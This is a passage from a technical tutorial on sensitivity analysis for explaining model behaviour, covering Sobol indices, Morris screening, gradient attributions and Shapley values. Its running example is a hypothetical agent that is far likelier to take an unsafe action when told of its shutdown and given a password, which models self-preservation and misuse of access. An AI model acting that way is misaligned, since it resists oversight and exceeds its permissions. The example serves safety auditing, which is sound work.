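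The most useful version here is the total index, which can be estimated by redrawing a single feature in a scenario and recording how much the score changes. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of any random quantity equals its variance. Half the average squared change in the score is therefore the variance that the feature causes while the others stay fixed. Dividing this by the overall variance gives the feature's total index.

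The procedure has four steps. Most authors call the two matrices A and B, but here they are called P and Q to avoid confusion with the agent's features.

1. Draw *N* random scenarios and write them as the rows of a matrix P, with one column per feature. Draw another *N* for a matrix Q.
2. For each feature *i*, copy P and replace column *i* with the same column of Q. Call the result P*ᵢ*.
3. Run the model on every row of P, Q and the *d* copies, which takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs.
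4. Compute the variance *V* of the scores from P, then apply Jansen's formulas, where *j* numbers the rows:

total index of *i* = (1/2*N*) Σ*ⱼ* [*f*(P*ⱼ*) − *f*(P*ᵢ,ⱼ*)]² / *V*

first-order index of *i* = 1 − (1/2*N*) Σ*ⱼ* [*f*(Q*ⱼ*) − *f*(P*ᵢ,ⱼ*)]² / *V*

The first formula compares rows that differ only in feature *i*. The second compares rows that have only feature *i* in common, so half their average squared difference is the variance that involves any of the other features. Dividing that by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the fraction that *i* explains by itself.

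For example, suppose a row of P has A and B present and C absent, with a score of 0.82, and the matching row of Q has A absent and B and C present. Replacing A's value in the row of P with the one from Q lowers the score to 0.02. Half the squared difference is 0.32. The score changes only when B is present in the row of P and the two rows differ in A, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average over many rows approaches 0.08. Dividing by the score's variance, 0.1209, gives A's total index of 0.662.

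An investigator who wants only total indices can skip the runs on Q, which leaves *N*(*d* + 1) runs, as many as Morris screening with *N* trajectories. But gsa-module gives 10 to 100 as the typical number of trajectories for Morris screening, and 100 to 10,000 as the typical *N* for Sobol indices. For 20 features, the full Sobol design with *N* = 1,000 takes 22,000 runs, compared with 210 for Morris screening with ten trajectories.

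The number of runs needed depends on whether one wants to rank the inputs or estimate the values of their indices. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula was among the best. Its median correlation with the true ranking was about 0.9, and it stayed near that level with only 2 to 20 runs per input. Four of the other formulas had correlations of about 0.35 or less. Some of these subtract one noisy estimate from another and can return total indices below 0 or above 1, whereas Jansen's formula averages squares and cannot go negative. The "true" indices were large-sample estimates from Jansen's formula, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A greater limitation for studying language models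 is that the test functions contained no interactions among more than three inputs.

Accurate values require many more model runs. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000. Adding matrices does not help, since Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that the two-matrix design outperformed designs with more.

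Quasi-random sampling often gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs. Random points leave gaps and clusters, while a quasi-random sequence places each new point to fill the space more evenly. The investigator generates points with 2*d* coordinates and uses the first *d* for P and the rest for Q. Jansen compared the two methods on a two-input function, with 3,072 runs per estimate. The estimates of one input's first-order variance had a relative spread of 55% with random points and 29% with quasi-random ones. Iooss and Lemaître report that the saving in runs can be tenfold. The saving is largest for smooth functions, so it is less certain when the inputs are words that are either kept or deleted.

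### Explaining one input with masks

So far the indices describe a model over a whole range of inputs. To explain the output for one photograph, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* keeps the photograph fixed and varies a mask laid over it. The mask has 11 by 11 cells, which makes 121 features, and each cell contains a random number *m* between 0 and 1. Every pixel under that cell becomes

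*m* × original value + (1 − *m*) × baseline value.

The region is intact at *m* = 1, replaced by the baseline, such as black or grey, at *m* = 0, and partly faded towards the baseline in between. The rows of P and Q are now masks, and the score is the network's confidence in the class it assigned to the original photograph. With *N* = 32, the design takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs, compared with 4.8 million if each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical photograph were a separate feature. A region's total index is its share of the variance across masked copies of this one picture, and the indices can be plotted as a heat map.

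Comparing a region's first-order and total indices shows how much of its influence comes from interactions with other regions, which a single heat map does not show. In one picture of a cat, the "lynx tips" on its ears have a high total index but affect the model's output only if an eye is also visible.

A word can't be partly removed, so for text the same method keeps each word if its number exceeds 0.5 and deletes it otherwise, which removes half the words on average. Short texts don't need sampling, because the model can be run on every masked version. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has only 64 masked versions, while the design with *N* = 32 would take 256 runs.

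The share of variance due to interactions depends on whether the masks are graded or on/off. Suppose the score is the product of two cells' mask values. With on/off masks, this is the AND function, and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance. With graded masks, it accounts for only a seventh, because a half-faded cell still lets the other have some effect. Comparisons of interaction shares between images and text should take the type of mask into account.

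Variance doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score, so a region can have a high index because covering it raises the score. The same paper therefore offers a signed variant, which gives the total index a plus sign if removing only that region from the original input lowers the score and a minus sign if removing it raises the score. The sign describes the region's effect only when everything else is intact, and for features that behave like XOR, it would change if another feature were missing.

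### The link with Morris screening

The formula for the total index squares the change in the score when one feature changes. For a feature that is either on or off, that change is Morris's elementary effect, so the two methods have an exact relation.

Assume that the features are independent and that each is on half the time. Redrawing feature *i* leaves it unchanged half the time, in which case the score doesn't move. The rest of the time the feature switches, and the score moves by the elementary effect, up or down. The average squared movement is therefore half the average squared elementary effect. The total index times the variance is half of that again, or a quarter of the average squared elementary effect. Since the average of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance,

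total index × variance = (μ² + σ²)/4.

For the announcement, μ and σ are both 0.40, so the right-hand side is 0.32/4 = 0.08. This matches the 0.04 from A's own term plus the 0.04 from its interaction with B. For time pressure, it is 0.0036/4 = 0.0009. For XOR, where μ = 0 and σ = 1, it is 1/4, which is the whole variance.

The formula also separates the feature's own effect from its interactions. Switching the feature on raises the mean score by μ, so the feature's own term is ±μ/2, with variance μ²/4. This equals the first-order index times the variance of the model's output. The remaining σ²/4 comes from all the feature's interactions. If each feature is on with probability *q* instead of one half, and the elementary effects follow the same distribution, *q*(1 − *q*) replaces the 1/4.

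For on/off features, Morris's μ provides first-order effects, as Sobol's method does, although Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, list the inability to provide them among the main drawbacks of Morris's method. They also object that the method cannot separate low-order from high-order interactions. This is still true for on/off features, but it is equally true of the total Sobol index.

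For such features, Morris's μ and σ give the same information about importance as the first-order and total indices. The methods differ in computing time mainly because people use them with different sample sizes. With ten trajectories, the standard error of A's average squared effect is about a third of its value, and reducing the error to a tenth of the value takes a hundred trajectories. Morris's design is slightly more efficient here because it switches the feature every time, whereas half of the random redraws leave it unchanged.

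In the earlier example, μ* ranked a condition that acts by itself just above four conditions that act only together. The identity corrects this ranking because it also includes σ, giving each of the four a total index of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for the condition that acts by itself. Ranking by first-order index would still put that condition first, because its first-order index is also 0.09 and the other four have only 0.06 each.

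Some practitioners combine the Morris statistics into one number, √(μ*² + σ²), which *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes as a summary measure. This number is close to the right quantity but exaggerates features whose effects change sign. Suppose one feature's effect is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, and another's is always 0.6. The combined number is 0.71 for the first and 0.60 for the second, although the second has the larger total index. Replacing μ* with μ gives 0.50 and 0.60, which ranks them correctly.

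For features that vary continuously, including graded masks, no such identity holds. Kucherenko and Iooss note that nobody had formally proved a link between μ* and the total index, and they give bounds based on derivatives instead. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the total index times the variance cannot exceed the average squared derivative divided by π². For a straight line, this bound is about 22% too high. For strongly curved functions, it can be so loose that ranking features by average squared derivative gives a very different order from ranking by total index.

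## Which interactions do gradient attributions miss?

Gradient methods differ in where they evaluate the gradient and how they combine the results, and both choices affect which interactions they miss. The plain gradient uses one input, Integrated Gradients uses the inputs along a line, and derivative-based sensitivity measures use inputs drawn from the whole range. All three need scores for inputs between "absent" and "present". The test functions' formulas give these scores. For example, AND is the product AB, so it equals 0.25 when both features are 0.5.

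### The gradient at one input

The plain gradient assigns feature *i* the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at the input under study.

For AND, the derivative with respect to A is B and the derivative with respect to B is A, so both features get 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). For OR, the derivatives are 1 − B and 1 − A, so both features get 1 at (0,0) and 0 at (1,1). When a prompt contains both forbidden phrases from the earlier example, the gradient therefore attributes the refusal to neither.

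The same thing can happen with a single feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The score rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero even though the score is 1 higher than at *x* = 0.

On the test functions, gradient attributions miss interactions only because they are computed at a single input. Each function is linear in each feature, so the derivative at an on/off input equals the elementary effect. The mean, mean absolute value and standard deviation of the gradients over all eight of the imaginary agent's scenarios would therefore equal the μ, μ* and σ of Morris screening.

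Gradient attributions can miss an interaction when a trained network is flat around the inputs in the data. *Explaining Explanations* describes a network that represents XOR and is flat around all four on/off inputs. Its output differs between these inputs, but its gradients at all four are close to zero, so averaging them does not reveal the interaction. The gradients are large only between these inputs, at points that never occur in the data.

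### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients collects those slopes. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, it gives feature *i*

(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice.

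The attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. For the agent, if the baseline is the empty scenario and the input contains all three facts, the announcement and the password get 0.40 each and time pressure gets 0.06. These add up to 0.86, without the double counting that comes from removing facts one at a time.

The table compares the two methods. Within each function, all features get the same value. Integrated Gradients follows a path from all features absent to all features present.

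| Function | Gradient, all absent | Gradient, all present | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Odd number of three | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Integrated Gradients includes interactions but divides them among the features, so its attributions don't show whether features interact. AND and OR get the same attributions as (A + B)/2, which has no interaction. The odd-number function gets the same attributions as the average of three features.

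In XOR, the effects cancel because each feature's derivative falls steadily from +1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so it averages zero. As *Explaining Explanations* points out, the input with both features present therefore gets the same attributions as the input with neither. Any method that satisfies completeness and treats the two features equally returns these zeros, so they are not an error in the method. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to zero because the score is 0 at both the baseline and the input, and the two features should get equal amounts because they play the same role.

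The main argument for choosing a straight line over other paths was also that it treats features with equal roles equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and prove four new characterisations. These theorems concern the right way to divide the score among features and give no reason to think that the resulting numbers reveal interactions.

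For a safety audit, a more serious limitation is that Integrated Gradients only attributes behaviour to features that differ between the baseline and the input. Suppose an auditor has a scenario with the shutdown announcement but no password. The agent misbehaves in 2% of runs at both the baseline and the input, and the password is absent everywhere on the line between them, so the announcement gets an attribution of zero. Integrated Gradients can explain the dangerous combination only after somebody has found it, whereas Morris screening and Sobol indices can find it if their samples include scenarios with both facts.

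For on/off features, gradient attributions also depend on the model's scores at values between on and off, which nobody can observe. The function A²B equals AND at all four on/off inputs, but Integrated Gradients gives A 2/3 and B 1/3 because the two functions differ between those inputs. Morris and Sobol designs that use only on/off values give the same results for both functions.

### Averaging squared gradients

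Derivatives cannot cancel if one squares them before averaging. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of feature *i* is

ν*ᵢ* = the mean of (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*)² over the perturbation distribution.

The mean squared derivative ν is a limiting case of Morris screening. As the step Δ shrinks, each elementary effect approaches the derivative at its starting point, so μ* approaches the mean absolute derivative and μ² + σ² approaches ν.

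If the features vary uniformly between 0 and 1, ν is 1/3 for each feature of AND, OR and XOR, and 1/9 for each feature of the odd-number function. Since ν is above zero for all of these features, including those of XOR, the claim that gradients miss interactions is false for this measure. But ν combines a feature's separate effect with its interactions, and it does not distinguish AND from XOR because it is 1/3 for both.

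The measure can also take little computation. Kucherenko and Iooss note that reverse-mode differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, finds all the derivatives at one input with at most four to six times the computation of one model run, however many features there are. For a picture with 150,528 features, this replaces the 150,529 runs of a single Morris trajectory.

### Why the squared gradient bounds the total index

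The previous section's derivative bound on the total index comes from the Poincaré inequality. If *u* is a function of one random input and has mean zero, then

mean of *u*² ≤ *C* × mean of (*u*′)².

Intuitively, a function cannot move far from its mean unless it is steep somewhere. The constant *C* depends only on the input's distribution. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, *C* is 1/π², and the function cos(π*x*) reaches equality. For a normally distributed input, *C* is the input's variance.

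Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the bound on the total index in three steps:

1. Fix every input except *xᵢ*, and subtract from *f* its average over *xᵢ*. The remainder, *u*, is the sum of all functional ANOVA terms that contain feature *i*. It has mean zero over *xᵢ*, and it has the same derivative as *f*, because the subtracted average doesn't depend on *xᵢ*.
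2. Apply the Poincaré inequality to *u* as a function of *xᵢ* alone.
3. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes the variance that involves feature *i*, and the right side becomes *C*ν*ᵢ*.

Dividing by the score's variance *V* gives

total index of *i* ≤ *C*ν*ᵢ*/*V*.

A feature with a small ν therefore has a small total index, so an investigator can discard it without estimating the index. The argument relies on the functional ANOVA, so it requires independent inputs, as *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) notes.

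### Tight and loose bounds

The bound can be exact for a pure interaction. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with independent standard normal inputs. Knowing only one input does not change the expected score, so both first-order indices are zero and both total indices are 1. The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, so ν₁ is the mean of *x*₂², which is 1. The constant *C* and the variance *V* are also 1, so the bound equals the true total index. The plain gradient at the average input (0,0), however, is zero for both features.

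A steep sigmoid gives the opposite result. Let *x* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the score be 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − 1/2))). Because there is only one feature, its total index is 1 for every *k*. But the mean squared derivative is about *k*/6, while the variance never exceeds 1/4. The bound on the total index is therefore 1.7 for *k* = 20, 7.0 for *k* = 100 and 68 for *k* = 1,000, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1.

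A steep effect can also distort rankings. Suppose the score is *x*₂ plus half of the sigmoid in *x*₁ with *k* = 100. The total indices are 0.42 for *x*₁ and 0.58 for *x*₂, but ν is 4.2 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂, which reverses the ranking. A loose bound can still rank inputs correctly. Kucherenko and Iooss give an eight-input product function for which the bound on the first input's index is 3.83, while the true index is 0.788. The bound overstates all eight indices by the same factor, so it preserves their order, and the bounds for the four negligible inputs are still only about 0.0005.

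Underestimation is more dangerous when an investigator wants to discard features. With *k* = 1,000, the sigmoid's derivative is below 0.05 outside a band 0.02 wide. A random sample of 100 points misses the band 13% of the time, and the estimated bound is then almost zero for a feature that explains all of the output's variance. Kucherenko and Iooss found a mild version of this problem on a four-input test function, where estimates of the bound from fewer than 30 points could fall below the true total indices. Morris screening with four levels avoids this problem on the sigmoid because its step of 2/3 always crosses the midpoint. However, Kucherenko and Iooss criticise Morris's large steps for missing variation much finer than the step.

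If the jump is perfectly sharp, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the inequality no longer applies. A yes-or-no score for whether a model refused has this kind of jump. A related problem arises when there is a gap between a feature's possible values. Roustant and colleagues consider an input that falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and a function that equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The derivative is zero wherever the input can fall, yet the score varies, so no constant *C* satisfies the inequality. An on/off feature is an extreme case, with only two possible values.

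### Weighted bounds

Giving some derivatives more weight than others can tighten the bound. For uniform inputs between 0 and 1, Kucherenko and Song multiply each squared derivative by *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*)/2 before averaging (*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, 2016). Dividing the result by the variance gives another upper bound, which is exact if the function is linear in *xᵢ*. For AND with graded features, the total indices are 4/7, or 0.57, while the unweighted bound is 0.69 and the weighted bound is exactly 4/7. The weighted bound is also exact for OR, XOR and the odd-number function. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) extends the weight to other distributions and to interactions among several inputs.

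This weight loosens the bound for the steep sigmoid, from 7.0 to 8.7 at *k* = 100, because it is largest at the midpoint, where the sigmoid is steepest. *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) instead fits the weight to the model. The paper estimates the feature's average effect from a sample of 150 runs and constructs the weight that makes the inequality exact for a function of that shape. A weight constructed from the sigmoid itself would lower the bound to 1 at every slope.

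In one test, a product of five effects, the unweighted bound for the most influential input was above 1, and only the fitted weight gave a useful value. In the river model, fitted and linear weights both gave sharp bounds for the influential inputs, except for the effect of the dyke's height on cost. The bounds there were rough, probably because that effect does not always rise or always fall. The fitted weight requires an average effect that does, so it cannot be constructed for a feature that acts only through XOR, whose average effect is flat.

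*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes the requirement that inputs be independent. Inputs within a block, such as the river's flow rate and the roughness of its bed, may depend on each other as long as the blocks are independent. With 80 sample points, the weighted bounds improved on the unweighted ones for every block and both outputs, although the bound on the effect of the dyke's height on the cost was still poor. These tests used a formula with eight inputs, so they are far from showing that the bounds would be useful for a language model.

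### Second derivatives

The natural way to measure an interaction with gradients is the mixed second derivative ∂²*f*/∂A∂B. For AND, OR and XOR, it equals the interaction from the first section at every point. For any smooth function, the average of this derivative over all values of A and B between 0 and 1 equals the interaction calculated from the four on/off scores.

The second derivative at a single input misses interactions in flat regions, just as the gradient does. ReLU networks are harder still because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except where the pieces join. *Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this smoothing does not change the first-order attributions, since the Integrated Gradients values for networks with ReLU and max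 functions agree with those for their SoftPlus approximations.

The method that *Explaining Explanations* proposes, Integrated Hessians, takes its name from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. It applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives A an attribution, and the second attributes that attribution to all the features. For two different features, the result is

Γ_AB = (A − A′)(B − B′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²*f*/∂A∂B dα dβ,

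with the second derivative taken at *x*′ + αβ(*x* − *x*′). Each feature also gets a self term, which is its Integrated Gradients attribution minus its interactions with all the others. All the terms together sum to the difference in score between input and baseline. For the test functions, with baseline zero and all features present, the values are as follows.

| Function | Self term of A | Interaction Γ_AB | Sum of all terms |
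|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1 |
| XOR | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Odd number of three | 4/9 | −1/18 | 1 |

The sign distinguishes AND from OR, which neither Integrated Gradients nor the usual Morris and Sobol statistics can do. XOR is no longer missed, because its self terms and interactions cancel only when added together.

The sizes of these terms are harder to interpret. *Explaining Explanations* describes the self term as the feature's main effect after removing interactions, but in AND, A gets a self term of 1/4 even though adding A alone to the baseline does nothing. In the odd-number function, Γ_AB is close to zero because the interaction between A and B changes sign as the third feature appears along the line. An investigator who looked only at the pairs would wrongly conclude that the three features act almost separately.

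The main benchmark could not have revealed this weakness. *Explaining Explanations* trained a network on scores that were sums of 20 pairwise interactions among ten inputs, then removed interactions in the order each method ranked them and retrained. In the results shown for one type of interaction, removing those that Integrated Hessians ranked highest raised the error faster than any rival method's ranking did, except for a sampled measure based on Shapley values. That measure was far slower and would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. In a demonstration on text, Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, a small language model that correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive. A simpler network that misclassified the sentence had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie"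 and "bad".

Squaring the mixed derivative before averaging also prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. Kucherenko and Iooss describe a measure that averages the squared mixed derivative over the perturbation distribution. This average, multiplied by both features' Poincaré constants and divided by the output variance, is an upper bound on the share of variance from all interactions that contain the pair, including those with further features. A small bound is therefore good evidence that the two features do not interact, either alone or together with others. For the odd-number function with uniform features, the bound is 1.48 and the true share is 1.

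### Access and discrete inputs

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Someone without it can approximate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and rerunning the model, but this takes *d* + 1 runs for *d* features, as many as a Morris trajectory, and so loses the efficiency of reverse-mode differentiation.

Gradients are also hard to apply to text, even for a developer with full access. The developer can differentiate the score with respect to a word's embedding vector, but a small change to that vector does not produce another word. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline follows a line of vectors, and only the last one represents real text. For a fact about a scenario, such as the shutdown announcement, there may be no obvious line to follow. Stating the fact can take several sentences, so the versions with and without it differ in length, and the investigator would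 have to invent a sequence of small changes to connect them.

Gradient attributions also need a score that varies smoothly. A developer can differentiate the probability that a model begins its answer with a particular refusal. But an agent acts by sampling words and passing them to tools, so the developer can't differentiate its rate of harmful actions over many runs in the same direct way. The smallest change an outsider can make to a prompt's wording is usually to replace or delete one word, and the resulting difference in the score is already an elementary effect.

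## How do these measures differ from Shapley values?

Shapley values average the same kind of differences as Morris screening, but over the orders in which one could add the features to a baseline. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, illustrates it with three partners, here called Ann, Ben and Cleo, who together earn 15 million Swiss francs. Each would earn 4 million alone. As pairs, Ann and Ben would earn 9 million, Ann and Cleo 10 million, and Ben and Cleo 11 million. Ann therefore adds 4 million if she joins first, 5 million if only Ben is there before her, 6 million if only Cleo is, and 4 million if she joins last. Her share is her average over the six possible orders, which is 4.5 million. Ben gets 5 million and Cleo 5.5 million.

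### Adding features in every order

For the imaginary agent, Shapley values divide up the rise in the probability of the unsafe action above the empty scenario's 2%. The announcement (A) adds 0.80 if the password (B) is already present and nothing otherwise. B comes before A in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.40, and B's is the same. Time pressure (C) adds 0.06 in every order, so its value is 0.06. The three values sum to 0.86, the whole difference between the empty scenario and the one with all three facts.

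In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. Here *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following properties: the shares sum to the total, features that always add the same amount get equal shares, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the shares for each.

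The Shapley values for the agent's facts are the same as those from Integrated Gradients. The two methods agree for any score that is linear in each feature when every feature goes from 0 to 1. For A²B, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each because they depend only on the four on/off combinations of A and B. An outsider can therefore compute Shapley values without gradients. Both methods share a limitation, which is that they give the announcement zero in a scenario with the announcement but no password.

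For on/off features, each difference in the formula is an elementary effect. If a Morris trajectory starts with every feature absent and switches them on in random order, its *d* + 1 runs provide one order for the Shapley average, which makes SensX closely related to Shapley sampling. Ordinary Morris trajectories can start anywhere, so Morris screening gives equal weight to every combination of the other features, whereas the Shapley value gives equal total weight to each combination size.

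The difference changes the ranking for the earlier agent, which has four conditions that act only together and a fifth that acts alone. μ* ranked the fifth condition first. Each of the other four is the last of the four to be added in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.20, which ranks it above the fifth at 0.12.

### Do Shapley values ignore interactions?

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) says that SHAP, a popular family of methods for computing Shapley values, "ignores feature interactions". *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) similarly says that Shapley values do not account for interactions when features combine nonlinearly. By contrast, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) argues that scoring a word such as "not" by itself would ignore interactions, and recommends the Shapley value because averaging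 over sets of other words takes them into account.

The agent settles the question. If Shapley values ignored interactions, A and B would both get zero, since neither does anything alone. A second form of the formula shows where the 0.80 goes:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ *m*(*S*)/|*S*|,

where the sum now runs over every set *S* that contains *i*, and *m*(*S*) is the part of the score that belongs to that set and to no smaller one. For on/off features and an all-absent baseline, *m*(*S*) is simply the coefficient in the formula for the score. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) puts it in words, the Shapley value divides each pure interaction uniformly among its features. The agent's 0.80AB thus becomes 0.40 for A and 0.40 for B. The odd-number function, written out, is A + B + C − 2AB − 2AC − 2BC + 4ABC, so A gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3 = 1/3.

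Shapley values do not separate an input's lone effect from its joint effects with other inputs. Suppose another agent misbehaves with probability 0.02 + 0.40A + 0.40B + 0.06C. Its Shapley values are also 0.40, 0.40 and 0.06. But keeping passwords away from this agent lowers the probability in the worst scenario only from 0.88 to 0.48, whereas doing so for the original agent lowers it to 0.08. *Shapley Sets* (2023) illustrates the same problem with the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input averages zero and equals 1 in the case to explain. All three inputs get a Shapley value of 1, although resetting X₂ or X₃ to zero would lower the output by twice as much as resetting X₁.

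This is the stronger version of Xu and colleagues' criticism. Their remedy addresses it by grouping features that interact significantly and giving each group one score. For the agent, the announcement and password together would score 0.80, and time pressure would score 0.06.

Another remedy is to report interactions separately. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) arranges "SHAP interaction values" in a square table, with interactions off the diagonal and the rest of each feature's Shapley value on it. The agent's table has 0 on the diagonal for A and B, 0.06 for C, and 0.40 in each of the two cells for the pair AB. The method still fails on the odd-number function, where all pairwise values are zero and each diagonal entry is 1/3, as if the three features acted separately. *Faith-Shap* (2022) objects that the index behind these values does not divide the whole score among the interactions,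 and argues that interaction scores should depend on the largest size of interaction to be reported.

### Three games and three kinds of effect

Game theorists call the rule that assigns a value to every set of players a "game". Fumagalli and colleagues classify attribution methods partly by the game they use:

- In the local game, a set's value is the model's score for one input when only the features in that set are known.
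- In the sensitivity game, it is the variance of that score across inputs, which is the variance one could explain by knowing those features.
- In the risk game, it is the negative of the model's average error when it has only those features.

The other main choice is how much of each interaction to include. A pure effect is what a feature adds when no other feature is present, so it includes no interactions. A full effect is what the feature adds when all the others are present, so it includes every interaction in full. The Shapley value is a partial effect, which includes an equal share of each interaction.

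In the sensitivity game, a feature's first-order index is its pure effect, its Shapley effect is its partial effect, and its total index is its full effect, each expressed as a share of the variance. The table gives the values for the agent. The local game covers the change from the empty scenario to the one with all three facts, and in the sensitivity game each fact is present half the time.

| Effect | Local game, A | Local game, sum over A, B and C | Sensitivity game, A | Sensitivity game, sum over A, B and C |
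|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0.06 | 0.331 | 0.669 |
| Partial | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.496 | 1 |
| Full | 0.80 | 1.66 | 0.662 | 1.331 |

Only the partial effects sum to the quantity under study. The full local effects are the drops from removing one fact at a time.

Fumagalli and colleagues show how the three kinds of effect can differ in sign in a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. The model scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive because it interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

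The risk game requires correct answers to compare with the model's, so it suits questions such as which parts of a prompt help a model to refuse the right requests. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the Shapley value in this game and calls the method SAGE. The paper argues that full effects make two features with identical information both appear useless, because removing either one does not increase the error. It also argues that pure effects underestimate features that are informative only together, because they test each feature alone. If the error is squared error and the "correct answer" is the model's own score, the drop in error equals the variance explained, and the risk game becomes the sensitivity game.

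Shapley's uniqueness proof applies only after someone has chosen the game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* notes that methods satisfying the same axioms often contradict each other in practice. Even for the agent, A's Shapley value in the local game depends on what replaces the missing facts. It is 0.40 with the empty baseline, but 0.30 if each missing fact is present half the time, because the amount to divide is then 0.88 minus the average score of 0.25.

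### Owen's ordering

Owen proved in 2014 that, for independent inputs, the Shapley value in the sensitivity game divides each term of the functional ANOVA equally among its members:

Shapley effect of *i* × variance = Σ σ²*_S*/|*S*|,

where σ²*_S* is the variance of the term for the set *S*, and the sum runs over all sets that contain *i*. The name "Shapley effect" comes from *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. For A, the calculation is 0.0400 + 0.0400/2 = 0.0600, which is 0.496 of the agent's variance of 0.1209.

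It follows that

first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index,

or 0.331 ≤ 0.496 ≤ 0.662 for A. Variances can't be negative, and the three measures include respectively none, a fraction and all of each interaction's variance. For C, which has no interactions, all three equal 0.007.

Sobol indices are easier to compute than Shapley effects, so Owen suggests using them as bounds. The bounds are close when interactions are weak. If every interaction is between two inputs, the Shapley effect is halfway between the bounds. But for the odd-number function, the bounds are 0 and 1 while the Shapley effect is 1/3, so they don't narrow the range of values it could take.

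The ordering can fail in the local game, where interactions can be negative. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) proves that it holds there if no pure effect or interaction is negative. OR breaks this condition because its two features interact negatively. If both features start absent, A has a pure effect of 1, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a full effect of 0, so the order is reversed.

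A feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices, and is less informative than the two together. AND, OR, XOR and the sum A + B all give each feature a Shapley effect of 1/2, because the effects must sum to 1 and the features play equal roles. The first-order and total indices together distinguish at least the sum, AND and XOR. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) found the same with a linear model of three equally important inputs, where the behaviour of interest was a failure event. The Sobol indices revealed interactions, while the Shapley effects gave only one number per input. Rabitti and Borgonovo therefore proposed a further index for interactions in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. The case for Shapley effects is stronger when inputs are dependent, because the effects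 still can't be negative, as Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

### Harmful or protective?

Shapley values in the local game have a sign and are in the units of the score. Total indices and μ* have no sign, so they can be equal for a feature that prevents harm and one that causes it.

Suppose the imaginary agent's instructions may also contain an explicit ban (D) on using any password it finds, and that the ban always works. The probability of the unsafe action becomes

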